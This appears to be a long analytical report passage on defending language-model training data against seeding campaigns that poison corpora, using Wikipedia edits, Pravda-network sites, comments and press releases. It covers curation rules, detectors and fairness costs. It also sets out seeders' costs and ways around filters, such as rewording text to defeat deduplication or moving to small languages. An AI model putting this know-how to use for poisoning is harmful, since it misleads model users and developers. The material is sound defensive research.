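Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. In January 2026 the Foundation cut its public copies from two a month to one and introduced a new export system, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public task tracker. The engineers said the advantage of the new files was stability, and the task doesn't mention random order or a waiting period.

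Curators don't have to wait for Wikimedia, though, because they can download each article's history and use a version that later editors had time to correct. The public files include these histories, and according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), the new system builds its files from a stored table of past revisions. Waiting for corrections matters even more for developers who use Wikimedia Enterprise's live feed, which delivers every change as it happens.

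### Patient editing that follows the rules

Waiting before adding new Wikipedia edits to training data does not protect against edits that nobody wants to undo. Wikipedia requires statements to be verifiable, meaning that readers can trace them to a published source. An editor who adds one polite, cited sentence a week can follow that rule and still slant the encyclopedia, especially when working with others.

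Wikipedia's volunteers have documented several such groups. In December 2009 the Arbitration Committee, the elected panel that settles English Wikipedia's hardest disputes, ruled that editors of articles on Eastern Europe had improperly coordinated through a private mailing list. These editors were real people with long editing histories, and the case depended on leaked messages. In 2015 volunteers blocked 381 accounts in a network they called Orangemoody for undisclosed paid editing and deleted 210 articles. The accounts belonged to a business that charged companies and individuals for articles about them.

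The evidence about the Pravda network is harder to interpret. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links, Ukrainian 580 and English 133. Most pointed to crimea-news.com, which belongs to the earliest part of the network.

DFRLab suggests that contributors used the sources strategically, partly because similar biographies in several languages cited the Pravda network. But editors who translate an article usually copy its references, which would produce the same overlap. Ukrainian Wikipedia often cited Pravda sites in articles that documented Russian military losses and called the war an invasion, which a pro-Kremlin campaign would be unlikely to promote. Many of these editors probably searched for a local report and used the first site that had one. Link counts can't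 distinguish them from people who planted links on purpose.

The links still matter because an honest editor who relies on Pravda can repeat a false claim in a neutral, encyclopedic voice. Text extraction may remove the references, so the curator has to check them first. Reading 1,672 pages at ten minutes each would take one person about seven weeks. It would be enough to drop the sentences that rest only on Pravda and keep the rest of each article.

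The citations could also raise Pravda's trust scores, since Wikipedia would be an obvious choice for a list of vetted sites. But Wikipedia marks its outgoing links as giving no ranking credit, so a curator can avoid this problem by ignoring marked links when calculating the scores.

### What Wikipedia's own tools can contribute

Administrators can protect an article so that only accounts with a certain age or record can edit it. They usually do this when a subject is in the news. Protection keeps out throwaway accounts, but an attacker can still wait until an account qualifies. Wikimedia Enterprise also warns that an article protected in one language may be open in another. Its data feed includes each article's protection status and each editor's record, so a curator can treat protection as a sign that an article has attracted bad edits and check the article's recent history.

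A sockpuppet is an extra account that someone uses to pose as a different person. When volunteers suspect one, they compare the accounts' habits, and a few trusted users can also compare network addresses. Curators can then use the findings to go through old copies of Wikipedia and remove what the blocked accounts wrote. This could also remove accurate text, since such accounts often make harmless edits to look normal, so it makes sense to keep any sentence that independent editors have since rewritten.

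English Wikipedia's editors also keep a public list of sources they have discussed repeatedly, with verdicts that range from reliable to banned, and they can block links to the worst sites. They update the list as sources change. The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2026) reports that in early 2026 they deprecated archive.today, a site that stores copies of web pages, after it altered content. An altered archive is a serious problem because it can change the evidence for an article that nobody has edited.

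A proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator would turn the English list into data, updated monthly, that outside users could apply automatically. Wikimedia's *WikiSignals.org* describes a related project that gathers reliability indicators for more than 70,000 websites. Either would let a curator find every sentence whose only source is a site that editors have rejected.

Wikimedia's revert-risk models estimate the chance that other editors will undo an edit. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these models, which compares an article before and after the edit to find the text the editor inserted, removed or changed. Separate language models score each kind of change, and another scores the article's title. A final classifier combines these scores with facts such as the size of the edit and, in some versions, who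 made it.

Trokhymovych and colleagues trained the system on up to 300,000 edits in each of 47 languages, made in the first half of 2022, and tested it on edits from the following week. It did better than ORES, the older system Wikipedia was using at the time. They also tried training it only on edits by people without accounts, because a model trained on everyone's edits can learn to rate edits as suspect just because newcomers made them.

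The model's measured error rates are acceptable for helping people decide which edits to read first, since a reader can skip a false alarm in a second. But a curator who deleted every flagged edit would lose a lot of good text. In a 2025 test on about 3.4 million German Wikipedia edits, recorded on Wikimedia Phabricator, a cutoff of 0.56 wrongly flagged 15% of the edits that nobody had undone. If nine in ten of the edits had not been undone, the model would have wrongly flagged more than 450,000. Wikimedia's engineers chose this rate on purpose. Another Phabricator task sets a target of about 15% for each edition and calls for dropping editions where the model does badly.

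In an example that Wikimedia Enterprise publishes, an editor with 1,632 earlier edits tried to simplify one cell in the summary box of the article on the 2024 Olympics, and the model gave the edit a 72% chance of being undone.

The models are also poorly suited to catching patient seeders, because they are trained on which edits get undone, and editors leave well-written, cited falsehoods alone. Those edits then count as acceptable work during training. Trokhymovych and colleagues left out edits that create new pages. Automoderator, a tool that automatically undoes likely vandalism, also skips them, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Code Coverage*. Curators therefore need a separate check for new articles.

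### A survival rule

Developers could keep only text that has survived many later edits. Wikimedia Enterprise argues that trust in an edit grows only over several revisions, and that a single revision can't establish it, even from the most trusted editor. Wikimedia already publishes an edit history, described in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Analytics Datasets*, that marks which revisions editors undid, and a tool from Community Data Science measures how long text persists across revisions.

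Suppose a curator keeps a sentence only if it has stood for at least 30 days and survived at least five later edits to the article, by at least three people unconnected with whoever added the sentence. The table applies this rule to a copy made on 1 June, using invented examples.

| Sentence | Age | Later edits by others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prank in a footballer's biography | 20 minutes | 0 | Left out |
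| The correct result of an election on 20 May | 11 days | 200 | Left out until the 1 July copy |
| A corrected boiling point, after six years of a wrong one | 5 days | 1 | Left out for at least 25 more days |
| An accurate new article about a beetle | 14 months | 1 | Left out, perhaps for years |
| A false claim about a laboratory, cited to a fake news site | 8 months | 40 | Kept |

The rule stops the prank, the kind of edit Carlini and colleagues worried about. But it delays three correct additions and lets through the false claim, which a source list might have caught.

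If an editor has corrected a wrong boiling point and the curator fills the gap with the last text that passed the rule, the error returns to the corpus. A false accusation removed from a living person's biography would return the same way. A curator should apply deletions immediately and delay only additions, even though this leaves some gaps. Seeders can delete true sentences too, so the curator should ignore a large deletion that somebody later undoes.

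How long a good sentence waits depends mostly on how often others edit its article. If they edit it r times a month, five edits take about 5/r months. An article with 50 edits a month gets five in three days, so its sentences wait only the 30-day minimum. The beetle article gets two edits a year, so its sentences wait two and a half years.

It would be sensible to require the five edits only for subjects that attract campaigns, such as politics, medicine and companies, and to accept articles on subjects like beetles after 30 days. The edit count is a rough measure of review, because someone who corrects a comma in one section has not necessarily checked the others. Even forty such corrections are poor evidence that anyone read the claim about the laboratory.

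### Organised editors with nothing to hide

Suppose a university holds an edit-a-thon, an event where people meet to improve Wikipedia. Thirty students open accounts on the same afternoon, use the university's network, work from one reading list and write about neglected women chemists. Their activity closely resembles that of thirty sockpuppets, so software that looks for coordination may flag them. A revert-risk model that uses information about editors may also rate their edits as risky because their accounts are new.

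The survival rule treats the students fairly well if the curator counts them as one group. Otherwise they would meet the five-edit requirement by tidying one another's sentences, and a seeder's team could do the same. Under this grouping, a biography has to wait for outside editors, but the students lose nothing else. As with the volunteers' note, disclosing the event shouldn't count against them, so the curator should group undisclosed teams the same way whenever it finds them. Under the 30-day rule for uncontroversial subjects, most of the chemists' biographies would be in the next copy or the one after.

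Advocates who edit openly are a harder case. Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group, has made 125 edits across 115 articles, adding factual passages about animal welfare to pages on companies and politicians. Some advocates now recommend such editing as a low-effort way to influence language models. Even if every added sentence is true, a company's article can end up with more about animal welfare than about its business. Wikipedia's editors already debate how much space a subject deserves, and they know the articles better than a curator does. A curator who wants to limit the effect can stop oversampling the affected passages and keep them in the corpus at their ordinary weight.

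### Editions with few editors

Survival is much weaker evidence in a small edition, where a sentence may last only because nobody has read it. Small editions also get fewer edits, so the five-edit requirement would remove much of their good text along with the bad, and their communities have little text to spare. DFRLab found 28 Pravda links in the Bashkir edition and 25 in the Tatar one. Both are minority languages in Russia, and it would fall to a handful of editors to notice the links.

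The automatic tools are more limited there too. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *CRS*, Wikimedia built another, language-independent revert-risk model because separate models for more than 250 projects would be hard to maintain. Few editions keep their own list of rated sources. The English list can help, since a banned web address is the same in every language, but it won't cover local outlets that English editors have never seen.

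In the worst case, the people running the campaign are also the ones who undo edits. An assessment commissioned by the Wikimedia Foundation concluded in 2021 that a group of administrators had controlled Croatian Wikipedia for about a decade and slanted its coverage of history toward nationalism. Any survival rule would have kept the slanted text and rejected the corrections that administrators removed. A revert-risk model trained on that edition would have learned to flag such corrections.

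For a small edition, a curator would do better to require only the 30 days, remove sentences that rely on known bad sources, and pay a few speakers of the language to read a sample. These readers should start with the articles on war, elections and national history and compare them with what other editions say. If the Croatian and Serbian articles on the same event disagree, that doesn't settle which is right, but it shows the readers what to check first.

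## Who loses when small and little-visited websites count for less

Small Wikipedia editions are hard to protect because few people read them closely, and most small websites have the same problem. Hardly anyone links to them or rates them, so a curator has almost no evidence about them. One response is to give every little-visited site less weight. The argument for doing so has four premises:

- Seeding campaigns run websites that hardly anyone visits.
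- Curators can measure visits, or something close to them.
- The innocent sites that lose weight add little to a model.
- Seeders cannot cheaply buy visitors or links.

Each of the four is only partly true. If all of them held, the rule would remove most of a campaign's text with almost no harm to the model.

### How many people visit Pravda's sites

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) is the usual evidence that Pravda sites have small audiences. It cites estimates by the analytics company Similarweb of 955 unique visitors a month for Pravda-en.com and 1,006 for NATO.news-pravda.com, compared with about 14.4 million for RT.com. The average Pravda site published about 2,000 articles a month, or roughly two for each visitor to either of those two Pravda sites.

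VIGINUM also used Similarweb and got much larger numbers for November 2023, ranging from 10,700 visits for the French site to 55,000 for the Spanish one, with 36,700 for the English one. One person can make many visits, but that can't explain the whole gap, because 955 people would have had to visit the English site 38 times each. The English site may have lost readers by 2025, perhaps to the network's newer addresses, or the estimates may be poor.

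Press reports have confused the units of the network's traffic. Computing's *France uncovers massive Russian disinformation campaign* reports VIGINUM's visits as visitors. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* gives fewer than 1,000 visitors a month in its text and fewer than 1,000 a day in a picture caption. NewsGuard's figures are monthly, but VIGINUM's average of 31,000 visits a month is about 1,000 a day, so either version has some basis. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, even labels the network "High Traffic".

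The western Pravda sites have small audiences, according to published figures, but VIGINUM's numbers cover only five of the 193 sites it found. Other campaigns don't need unpopular sites. The propaganda that Llama reproduced came from RT and a Chinese state broadcaster, and seeders who comment on newspapers' pages or edit Wikipedia are using sites that already have an audience.

### Measuring a small audience

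Common Crawl doesn't record visits, so a curator would have to buy traffic estimates, which are likely to be least accurate for the smallest sites. Suppose a company estimated traffic by following one internet user in 1,000. For a site with 955 monthly visitors, it would see about one visitor in an average month and none in 38% of months. The company could hardly tell a site with 300 visitors from one with 3,000.

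Links are free to count, but they don't measure visits. Parents may check a village school's website every morning without linking to it, because few of them have websites. An abandoned software manual may have thousands of links to it and no readers. A curator who uses links as a substitute for visits would penalize the school.

### What the model would miss

The best support for the idea that small sites add little comes from quality filtering, which discards most of the web and still improves benchmark scores. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, 2026) trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller selections of web text, chosen by a quality classifier. For four of the five sets of good examples they tried, scores on school science questions generally rose as the selection became stricter. With the fifth, a set of mathematical pages, scores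 fell once the selection became too narrow.

However, the selected pages did not closely resemble the good examples. The classifier scores pages higher when they are like the good examples and unlike the rest of the web, so the models improved mainly because it removed noise. It uses only a page's text, so this result doesn't show that pages from little-visited sites are worse. Badoni and colleagues' experiments, in which the fringe of the web improved models' benchmark results, suggest that many are not worse.

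Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, question whether filtering helps at all once developers have enough computing. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of many sizes for many passes over each version. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little computing, but the best once models had at least 330 million parameters and had trained for long enough. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

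This is a weaker objection than it sounds. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full pool of 240 trillion tokens might beat a standard filtered version at around 10^30 operations. By the approximation they use,

operations ≈ 6 × training tokens × parameters

so that is enough to train a model of 7 trillion parameters for about 100 passes over the whole pool. They also measured how well models predict text, and they note that somebody could construct harmful data that looks like good text but is false. They did not find much of it in Common Crawl, but a seeding campaign would supply exactly that.

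Ostendorff estimated how many good pages Common Crawl itself misses. For each host, he multiplied the number of addresses that the crawler had discovered but not fetched by the share of fetched pages that passed a quality filter. If the crawler had discovered 1,000 pages on a host and fetched 200, of which 50 passed the filter, the estimate would be 800 × 25%, or 200 missed good pages. For the crawl of early 2024, the total was 58 million pages. At 1,000 tokens a page, that is about a tenth of the text on which Tice and colleagues trained each of their models.

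The estimate assumes that unfetched pages are as good as fetched ones, and Ostendorff did not fetch any to check. About 62% of the missing pages were on 369,534 hosts, an average of roughly 97 pages each. Many belonged to national and regional newspapers and to archives of scholarly work. Addresses ending in .uk made up 6.1% of the hosts but held 23% of the missing pages.

Link centrality guides the crawl, so the missing pages may partly result from judging sites by reputation. Ostendorff doesn't show that low centrality caused the gap, though, and regional newspapers are not the smallest sites on the web. Common Crawl had fetched nearly every known page on most hosts, and the typical host in that group had only 4% good pages. If most of these hosts are small, that gives some support to the view that small sites add little, at least by a quality filter's standards.

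### Getting visitors and links

Pravda is the best evidence that readers are hard to attract. Its operator published millions of articles and, according to VIGINUM, worked on search optimisation, but the audience stayed small. VIGINUM found the French site at the top of Google's results for the odd query "leader palestine syndicate" but not among the first results for "France Ukraine". However, an operator who doesn't care about readers has no reason to spend money attracting them. If curators favoured sites with more visits, operators could have a reason to seek traffic, and visits are easier to fake than readers because a program can load a page.

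The Pravda network gained links more easily. ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, found 919 websites outside the network that linked to Pravda articles between July 2024 and July 2025. VIGINUM recorded a user adding two Pravda pages as sources to a French Wikipedia article about a naval operation in the Red Sea, the day after the article was created. Wikipedia marks such links as giving no credit to the linked page, but other sites don't always do so.

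### Why rare campaigns make false alarms common

Even a good detector will mostly flag innocent sites if campaigns are rare. As an illustration, take 50 million domains, about the number in one of Kondrup and colleagues' monthly graphs, and suppose that 5,000 of them belong to seeding campaigns. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then flags

0.90 × 5,000 = 4,500 seeding sites

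0.01 × 49,995,000 ≈ 500,000 innocent sites

so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. The real precedent is Hounsel and colleagues' pilot, where about five flags in a hundred were right.

The table varies the example. The third row assumes two detectors that make unrelated mistakes and requires both to flag a site. The last row penalizes every site with no incoming links. Their share, about 42%, comes from Gyöngyi and colleagues' 2003 index, and the row generously assumes that the rule catches every campaign site.

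| Invented rule | Seeding sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% caught, 1% false alarms | 4,500 | 500,000 | 0.9% |
| 90% caught, 0.1% false alarms | 4,500 | 50,000 | 8% |
| Two unrelated detectors of the first kind | 4,050 | 5,000 | 45% |
| Every site without links | 5,000 | 21 million | 0.02% |

If a detector is accurate, downweighting the sites it flags by mistake does little harm to the corpus as a whole. In the first row, 1% of innocent sites would count for a tenth of their normal amount, and a developer would hardly notice. A rule based only on obscurity would do much more harm, because it would cut about 42% of all sites to a tenth of their normal weight. Even when the total loss is small, it may fall on particular kinds of people.

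### Whose pages content filters removed

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose text developers' existing filters remove. They found 10.3 million English-language websites with an "about" page and used those pages to work out each owner's interests, occupation and country. They then ran one other page from each site through ten filters: five models that score quality, four tools that detect English, and the set of rules on length, repetition and symbols behind DeepMind's Gopher model.

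The Gopher rules removed more than a quarter of all the pages, but the share varied a lot:

| Sites grouped by | Least affected | Most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |
| Owner's stated role | Counsellor, 16% | Jewelry designer, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |
| Type of owner | Individuals, 25.9% | Organisations, 28.3% |

Lucy and colleagues tested most of the other filters by removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and counting how many belonged to each group. A classifier modelled on GPT-3's and trained on Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. When the researchers kept only the 10% of pages it scored highest, 38% of news correspondents' pages remained.

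Filters usually removed pages for innocent reasons. Fashion sites, for example, often listed products beside pictures, so they had little prose. One English detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because it misclassified local names as another language and partly because the Eastern Asian pages included translations. Filters removed slightly more pages from less prestigious occupations, but a country's wealth made no significant difference.

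Lucy and colleagues tested filters from the era of GPT-3 and the first LLaMA models, so their results describe earlier practice better than current practice. They also tested each filter separately, while real pipelines run several in a row.

Two later studies looked at the people a text mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over samples from an August 2024 crawl. A blocklist of sexual words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. They conclude that filters affect women most, which roughly fits the results for filters that look for harmful language. But the two quality classifiers removed far more text, and they removed a larger share of the mentions of men. One removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women.

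*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared filters with the judgment of two linguistics students, who read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged, such as one praising a drag queen as a compelling character. That figure may not hold for flagged text in general, because the sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students made the same choice 85% of the time, but their agreement was only moderate after correction for chance (0.46, where 1 is perfect).

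All three studies measured filters that score text by its wording, so they give no direct evidence about reputation weights. A reputation rule would keep the sentence about the drag queen in a famous magazine and penalize it on an unknown blog. Ostendorff's simulation is more relevant because it selected hosts by centrality. This nearly halved the number of top-level domains, but the simulation did not record who owned the sites. Researchers could fairly easily check which trades and regions a centrality threshold removes by combining Common Crawl's link scores with *AboutMe*, which gives a country for 6.5 million of its sites.

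### Honest sites that few people link to

New sites have few links. If a town's newspaper closes and three of its reporters start a website, a link formula will score their council reports much like those of a fake local paper for the first year. Curators can reduce this problem by scoring old pages with the latest link graph, which restores the 2023 articles of a site that has earned a good reputation by 2026. This doesn't help a site that closed before anyone linked to it.

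Personal sites did slightly better than organisations' sites under nearly all the content filters in *AboutMe*, mostly because individuals write more prose and less product copy. A reputation rule would probably reverse that, since companies and charities have partners who link to them. A retired engineer's notes on repairing one model of water pump might be the only good account of it anywhere, even if only three people read them in a month. If those notes count for less in training, people who ask a chatbot about the pump lose out. The engineer may not mind, since Lucy and colleagues point out that some owners would rather not have their writing in training data.

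A single worldwide threshold for links would make good sites in small languages look obscure, because fewer domains exist to link to them. If one domain in 1,000 links to a good site, the site gets 20,000 links in a language with 20 million domains but only five in a language with 5,000.

In regions where local sites have few links pointing to them, downweighting little-linked sites may not reduce propaganda's share of the local text. NewsGuard lists Burkina Faso and Niger among the countries that Pravda's sites target. Suppose a corpus holds 900 pages from honest but little-linked local sites in such a country and 100 pages from Pravda. If both groups get a weight of 0.1, they count as 90 and 10 pages, so Pravda still supplies a tenth of the local text. Well-known foreign outlets keep their full weight, so the model learns about the country mostly from abroad.

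### Remedies and their weaknesses

Reviewing half a million flagged sites before removing any, at ten minutes each, would take one person about 42 years. Requiring two unrelated detectors to agree would cut the list to about 9,000 sites, or nine months' work. But detectors are seldom unrelated. A new site on a cheap server may have few links and a suspicious-looking registration, both because its owner has little money. Reviewers also need to read the site's language, and a tired reviewer may trust the flag without checking.

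**Appeals.** A developer could offer a page where anyone can look up a domain's weight and object to it. Seeders, including Pravda's operator, could look up their own sites and appeal just as easily. Owners with staff and time would be best able to appeal, and nobody would do so for sites whose owners have died or abandoned them.

In the corpus that Gao and colleagues examined, about 98% of hosts had fewer than roughly 100 documents. A cap of 100 documents on each unknown host would therefore remove nothing from nearly all of them, while a weight of 0.1 would remove nine-tenths of the text from every one. But the cap would also let through more of Pravda's text. It would reduce the 290 or so documents that each Pravda site would place in a year to 100, while the weight would reduce them to 29. The cap would be stricter than the weight only if the sites published more than about three and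 a half times as much.

A curator could reserve a quota of the corpus for unknown sites. Ostendorff suggests something similar for crawlers, which could set aside some of their budget for broad exploration and monitor coverage by language, but he has not tested it. Suppose a tenth of a corpus the size of Dolma 3 were divided equally among 25 million unknown sites. Each would get about 12 documents, and 5,000 seeding sites together would get about 63,000. Without any limit, 5,000 sites as prolific as Pravda's would place about 1.45 million. But 63,000 documents are still plenty to plant a false claim if they all repeat it, and dividing the quota by page instead of by site would give most of it to the sites that published most.

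Weighting sites within a language or country, for example by comparing Basque sites only with one another, removes the unfairness of a worldwide threshold. Ostendorff's results give this some support, since PageRank rises with quality among hosts that share a top-level domain, even where the relationship is hard to see in the web as a whole. But he warns that a correlation within one language doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. The curator also has to put each site in the right group, which is difficult for a Moroccan blog in French on a .com address, or for English pages from Asia that language detectors misread.

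The more serious weakness is that a seeder needs very few links to rank well in a small group. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) reports that the network already publishes in Catalan, Galician, Basque and Welsh. ISD found 919 outside sites linking to the network, 616 of which did not publish in English. If a typical Basque site has five links, a Pravda edition with ten would rank above most honest Basque sites and gain weight from the change.

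Small languages do have an advantage, because people can check more of the text by hand. A Basque speaker who spent ten minutes on each of the 100 sites that supply the most Basque text would finish in about two working days, and those sites would almost certainly include an edition that publishes thousands of articles a month.

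## How seeders adapt, and what each side pays

If a reviewer removes a seeder's Basque edition, the seeder can open another under a new name or put the same stories somewhere the reviewer isn't looking. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much money and effort it takes to get a document into the corpus.

Suppose a seeder needs k documents in the final corpus. Each attempt to place one costs c and succeeds with probability p, the inclusion probability. The seeder then has to make about k/p attempts and pay

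kc / p

A defense can lower p, as filters and weights do, or raise c, as a newspaper does when it requires commenters to register. Cutting p to a tenth or raising c tenfold multiplies the seeder's cost by ten.

### The price of 2,000 documents

Seeders don't publish their costs, so the table assumes one cent per attempt. The target of 2,000 documents is the low end of the range that *Believe It or Not* reports for planting a false fact. For the seeder's own websites, the table assumes that a crawler fetches half of the pages and that 1.2% of those survive, the average for Dolma 3.

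The calculation for comments on other people's pages uses Graf and colleagues' estimate of 0.13%. At one cent per page tried, each posted comment costs about 29 cents, because only 3.4% of pages have a comment section.

| Route | Inclusion probability | Pages to try | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own sites | 0.6% | 333,000 | $3,300 |
| Own sites, sampled at a weight of 0.1 | 0.06% | 3.3 million | $33,000 |
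| Comments | 0.13% | 1.5 million | $15,000 |
| Comments, if moderators delete nine in ten | 0.013% | 15 million | $150,000 |

The costs in the comment rows are too low, because a 37-word comment holds about a tenth as much text as the documents that planted the false facts. Matching the amount of text would raise both costs about tenfold.

Even so, a government could easily afford any of the costs in the table. The 333,000 pages in the first row equal about a month of the Pravda network's output in 2024. An operator who already publishes for search traffic or for a sponsor pays nothing extra to reach training data.

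A cap on each operator changes what the seeder has to buy. If no operator can place more than C documents, and it costs I to set up an operator that a curator can't connect to the others, the bill becomes

kc / p + (k / C) × I

With a cap of 100 documents per operator and an assumed cost of $5,000 for each operator, the seeder needs 20 operators, which cost $100,000 in total. Language models have made pages almost free, but they reduce the cost of operators much less, because each one needs its own servers, registrations and publishing habits, and time to look established. The seeder faces these costs only if the curator can recognise which sites belong together. Otherwise, a new operator costs no more than a domain name.

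### Four ways to adapt

The cases below show that each route exists. None of them shows a seeder changing course because of a filter on training data.

Blocklists, reputation scores and operator caps apply to websites, so a seeder can avoid them by placing text on somebody else's site. VIGINUM, for example, saw a user add Pravda links to French Wikipedia. The seeder gives up control of the text, though, since moderators can delete it and the site's owner can change the page.

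Moving to someone else's site also leaves evidence that a seeder's own server would not. The site's owner may have account names, network addresses or an invoice, and a curator who compares two crawls can see which text was added between them.

Rules against websites with hidden owners may push seeders toward text with a named client, such as paid press releases. Glassbridge, a group of four Chinese public-relations firms, used both kinds of publishing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Deindexes Chinese Propaganda Network*, the firms' sites pose as independent news outlets. Shanghai Haixun Technology hosts over 600 of the sites, a firm Google calls DurinBridge hosts over 200, and the other two host over 100 each. Google also connects the firms to two newswire services. The Record's *Google takes down fake news sites* reports that Google blocked more than 1,000 of the sites from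 Google News and Google Discover.

According to DFRLab, Common Crawl captured the press releases on the Glassbridge domains because, unlike the firms' own articles, they don't load by script. The advertisers' text could therefore reach a model, while the propaganda beside it apparently did not. Llama had memorized the Chinese state broadcaster's release, and DFRLab credits its copy of that release to PR Newswire, a mainstream distribution service, so a seeder doesn't need fake outlets to use this route.

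Press releases are an expensive way to seed many documents. If one costs an assumed $300 to distribute and one in ten reaches the corpus, 2,000 documents cost $6 million, compared with $3,300 on the seeder's own sites. But a PR firm that seeds on the side can make money on each attempt, because its clients pay it to publish.

This route leaves business records. *Networks of Inauthentic News Sites* (2024), from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, found that one person appears to be Shanghai Haixun's shareholder, legal representative, executive director and manager. It also found that the firm's sites republish identical stories from Chinese sources alongside commercial releases. Graphika's *Glass Onion* found that the Chinese firms behind a set of deceptive websites had contracts with entities linked to the Communist Party.

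Such records make the supplier easier to identify than the customer. Graphika couldn't determine whether those entities knew that the websites were deceptive. Taiwan News reports that Google did not confirm who hired the Glassbridge firms, though it thinks a shared customer may have outsourced the distribution. A curator can act on the supplier alone by capping how much of its output enters the training data and keeping one copy of each release. The clients' own websites should keep their normal weight, because a plumbing company that bought an announcement has done nothing wrong.

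Rewording is the cheapest adaptation, and it defeats deduplication. If each copy costs 1 cent and deduplication reduces twenty copies to one, the seeder pays 20 cents per distinct document. If a language model rewords each copy for an assumed tenth of a cent, the seeder pays 1.1 cents. When Graf and colleagues tried rewording comments, it did little to get them past the other filters. The leaked plan for Germany in the Social Design Agency's files already involved edited articles, but it is unclear how heavily the agency meant to edit them.

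The reworded pages still make the same claim, because the seeder wants to spread it. They therefore tend to stay in one narrative cluster, and they may share the original's mistakes. To find them, the curator has to match pages by meaning, which takes far more compute than MinHash.

Seeders can also move from English to languages with less text and weaker filters. OODA Loop's *Google blocks over a thousand fake news websites spreading pro-China content* lists Poland, Turkey and Vietnam among Glassbridge's targets, along with the United States, Germany and Japan. Graf and colleagues expect that attackers could more easily saturate the text of a small language. The inclusion probability may also be higher in such languages, because developers with little text can't discard much of it.

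Seeding in a small language reaches fewer people, unless models also repeat the claims in other languages. Kazdan and colleagues' results make that plausible for large models but don't prove it. A campaign is also easier to detect in a small language. If a campaign seeds 2,000 documents, they are one in 500,000 in a language with a billion documents, but one in 50 in a language with 100,000, where a person who reads 200 at random should find about four of them.

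### What the defender pays

Routine filtering is cheap. *FLUX* (2026) measured how much processor time three curation pipelines need to filter a terabyte of crawled pages. FineWeb took 301 processor-hours, DataComp-LM took 296, and FLUX, the pipeline the paper presents, took 47. At an assumed five cents per processor-hour, filtering a terabyte costs about $2 to $15.

Filtering documents by topic takes more compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. They first searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, which needs only ordinary processors, and passed the 92% that contained fewer than two. They then used a small classifier to choose which of the remaining 8% to remove.

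The whole effort took 0.83% of the operations needed for one training run. Preparing examples and training the classifier took about 70% of that, and a developer would have to repeat most of this work for each new subject. Scanning the corpus took the rest.

Counting operations slightly understates the computing resources the filter used, presumably because the small classifier left the chips idle much of the time. The filter occupied 80 high-end chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 that one training run took. Running it on the 9.7 billion documents in Dolma 3 after deduplication would take about 56,000 chip-hours, or $112,000 at an assumed $2 an hour, which a large developer could afford.

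The two-stage filter lowered the average score on questions about the unwanted material from 39.7% to 30.5% without lowering scores on general benchmarks.

O'Brien and colleagues knew what they were looking for, though. They started from a collection of 24,453 scientific papers that experts had already gathered as examples of the unwanted material. Its creators spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. Defenders against a seeding campaign, by contrast, may not know its topic until somebody notices the campaign.

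Knowing the topic isn't enough either. In biology, the subject was the problem, so a classifier only had to recognise it, whereas false and true reports about Ukraine's president share a subject. A search for his name would send a large part of the war reporting to the classifier, which would then have to determine whether he really held a call with the Belgian prime minister. Once investigators have exposed a campaign, its pages provide examples of what to remove, but the curator also needs honest articles on the same subjects, including ones that debunk the claims.

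Inventing the examples is risky. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) lacked labelled documents about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones. Of the six methods they tried, a large model following written rules did best on these documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. It needed too much compute to run on a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model trained for the task, which scored 0.94.

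Chen and colleagues also tried using the large model to check what the small one flagged. This did worse than the small model alone, and models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the cause is that real documents differ too much from the invented ones. A curator who tests a propaganda detector on made-up propaganda could be misled in the same way.

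Language models can also check each document against a condition written in plain words, such as whether it reports a particular phone call. *CascadeFilter* (2026) puts the cost of one such check at about $0.0003 per record, but notes that its totals still need to be checked for double counting. At that price, checking all of Dolma 3's deduplicated documents for one claim would cost about $2.9 million. Checking only the 5% that might concern politics, health and similar subjects would cost $144,000 per claim. It therefore makes sense to group documents into narrative clusters first and check individual claims only in the suspicious clusters.

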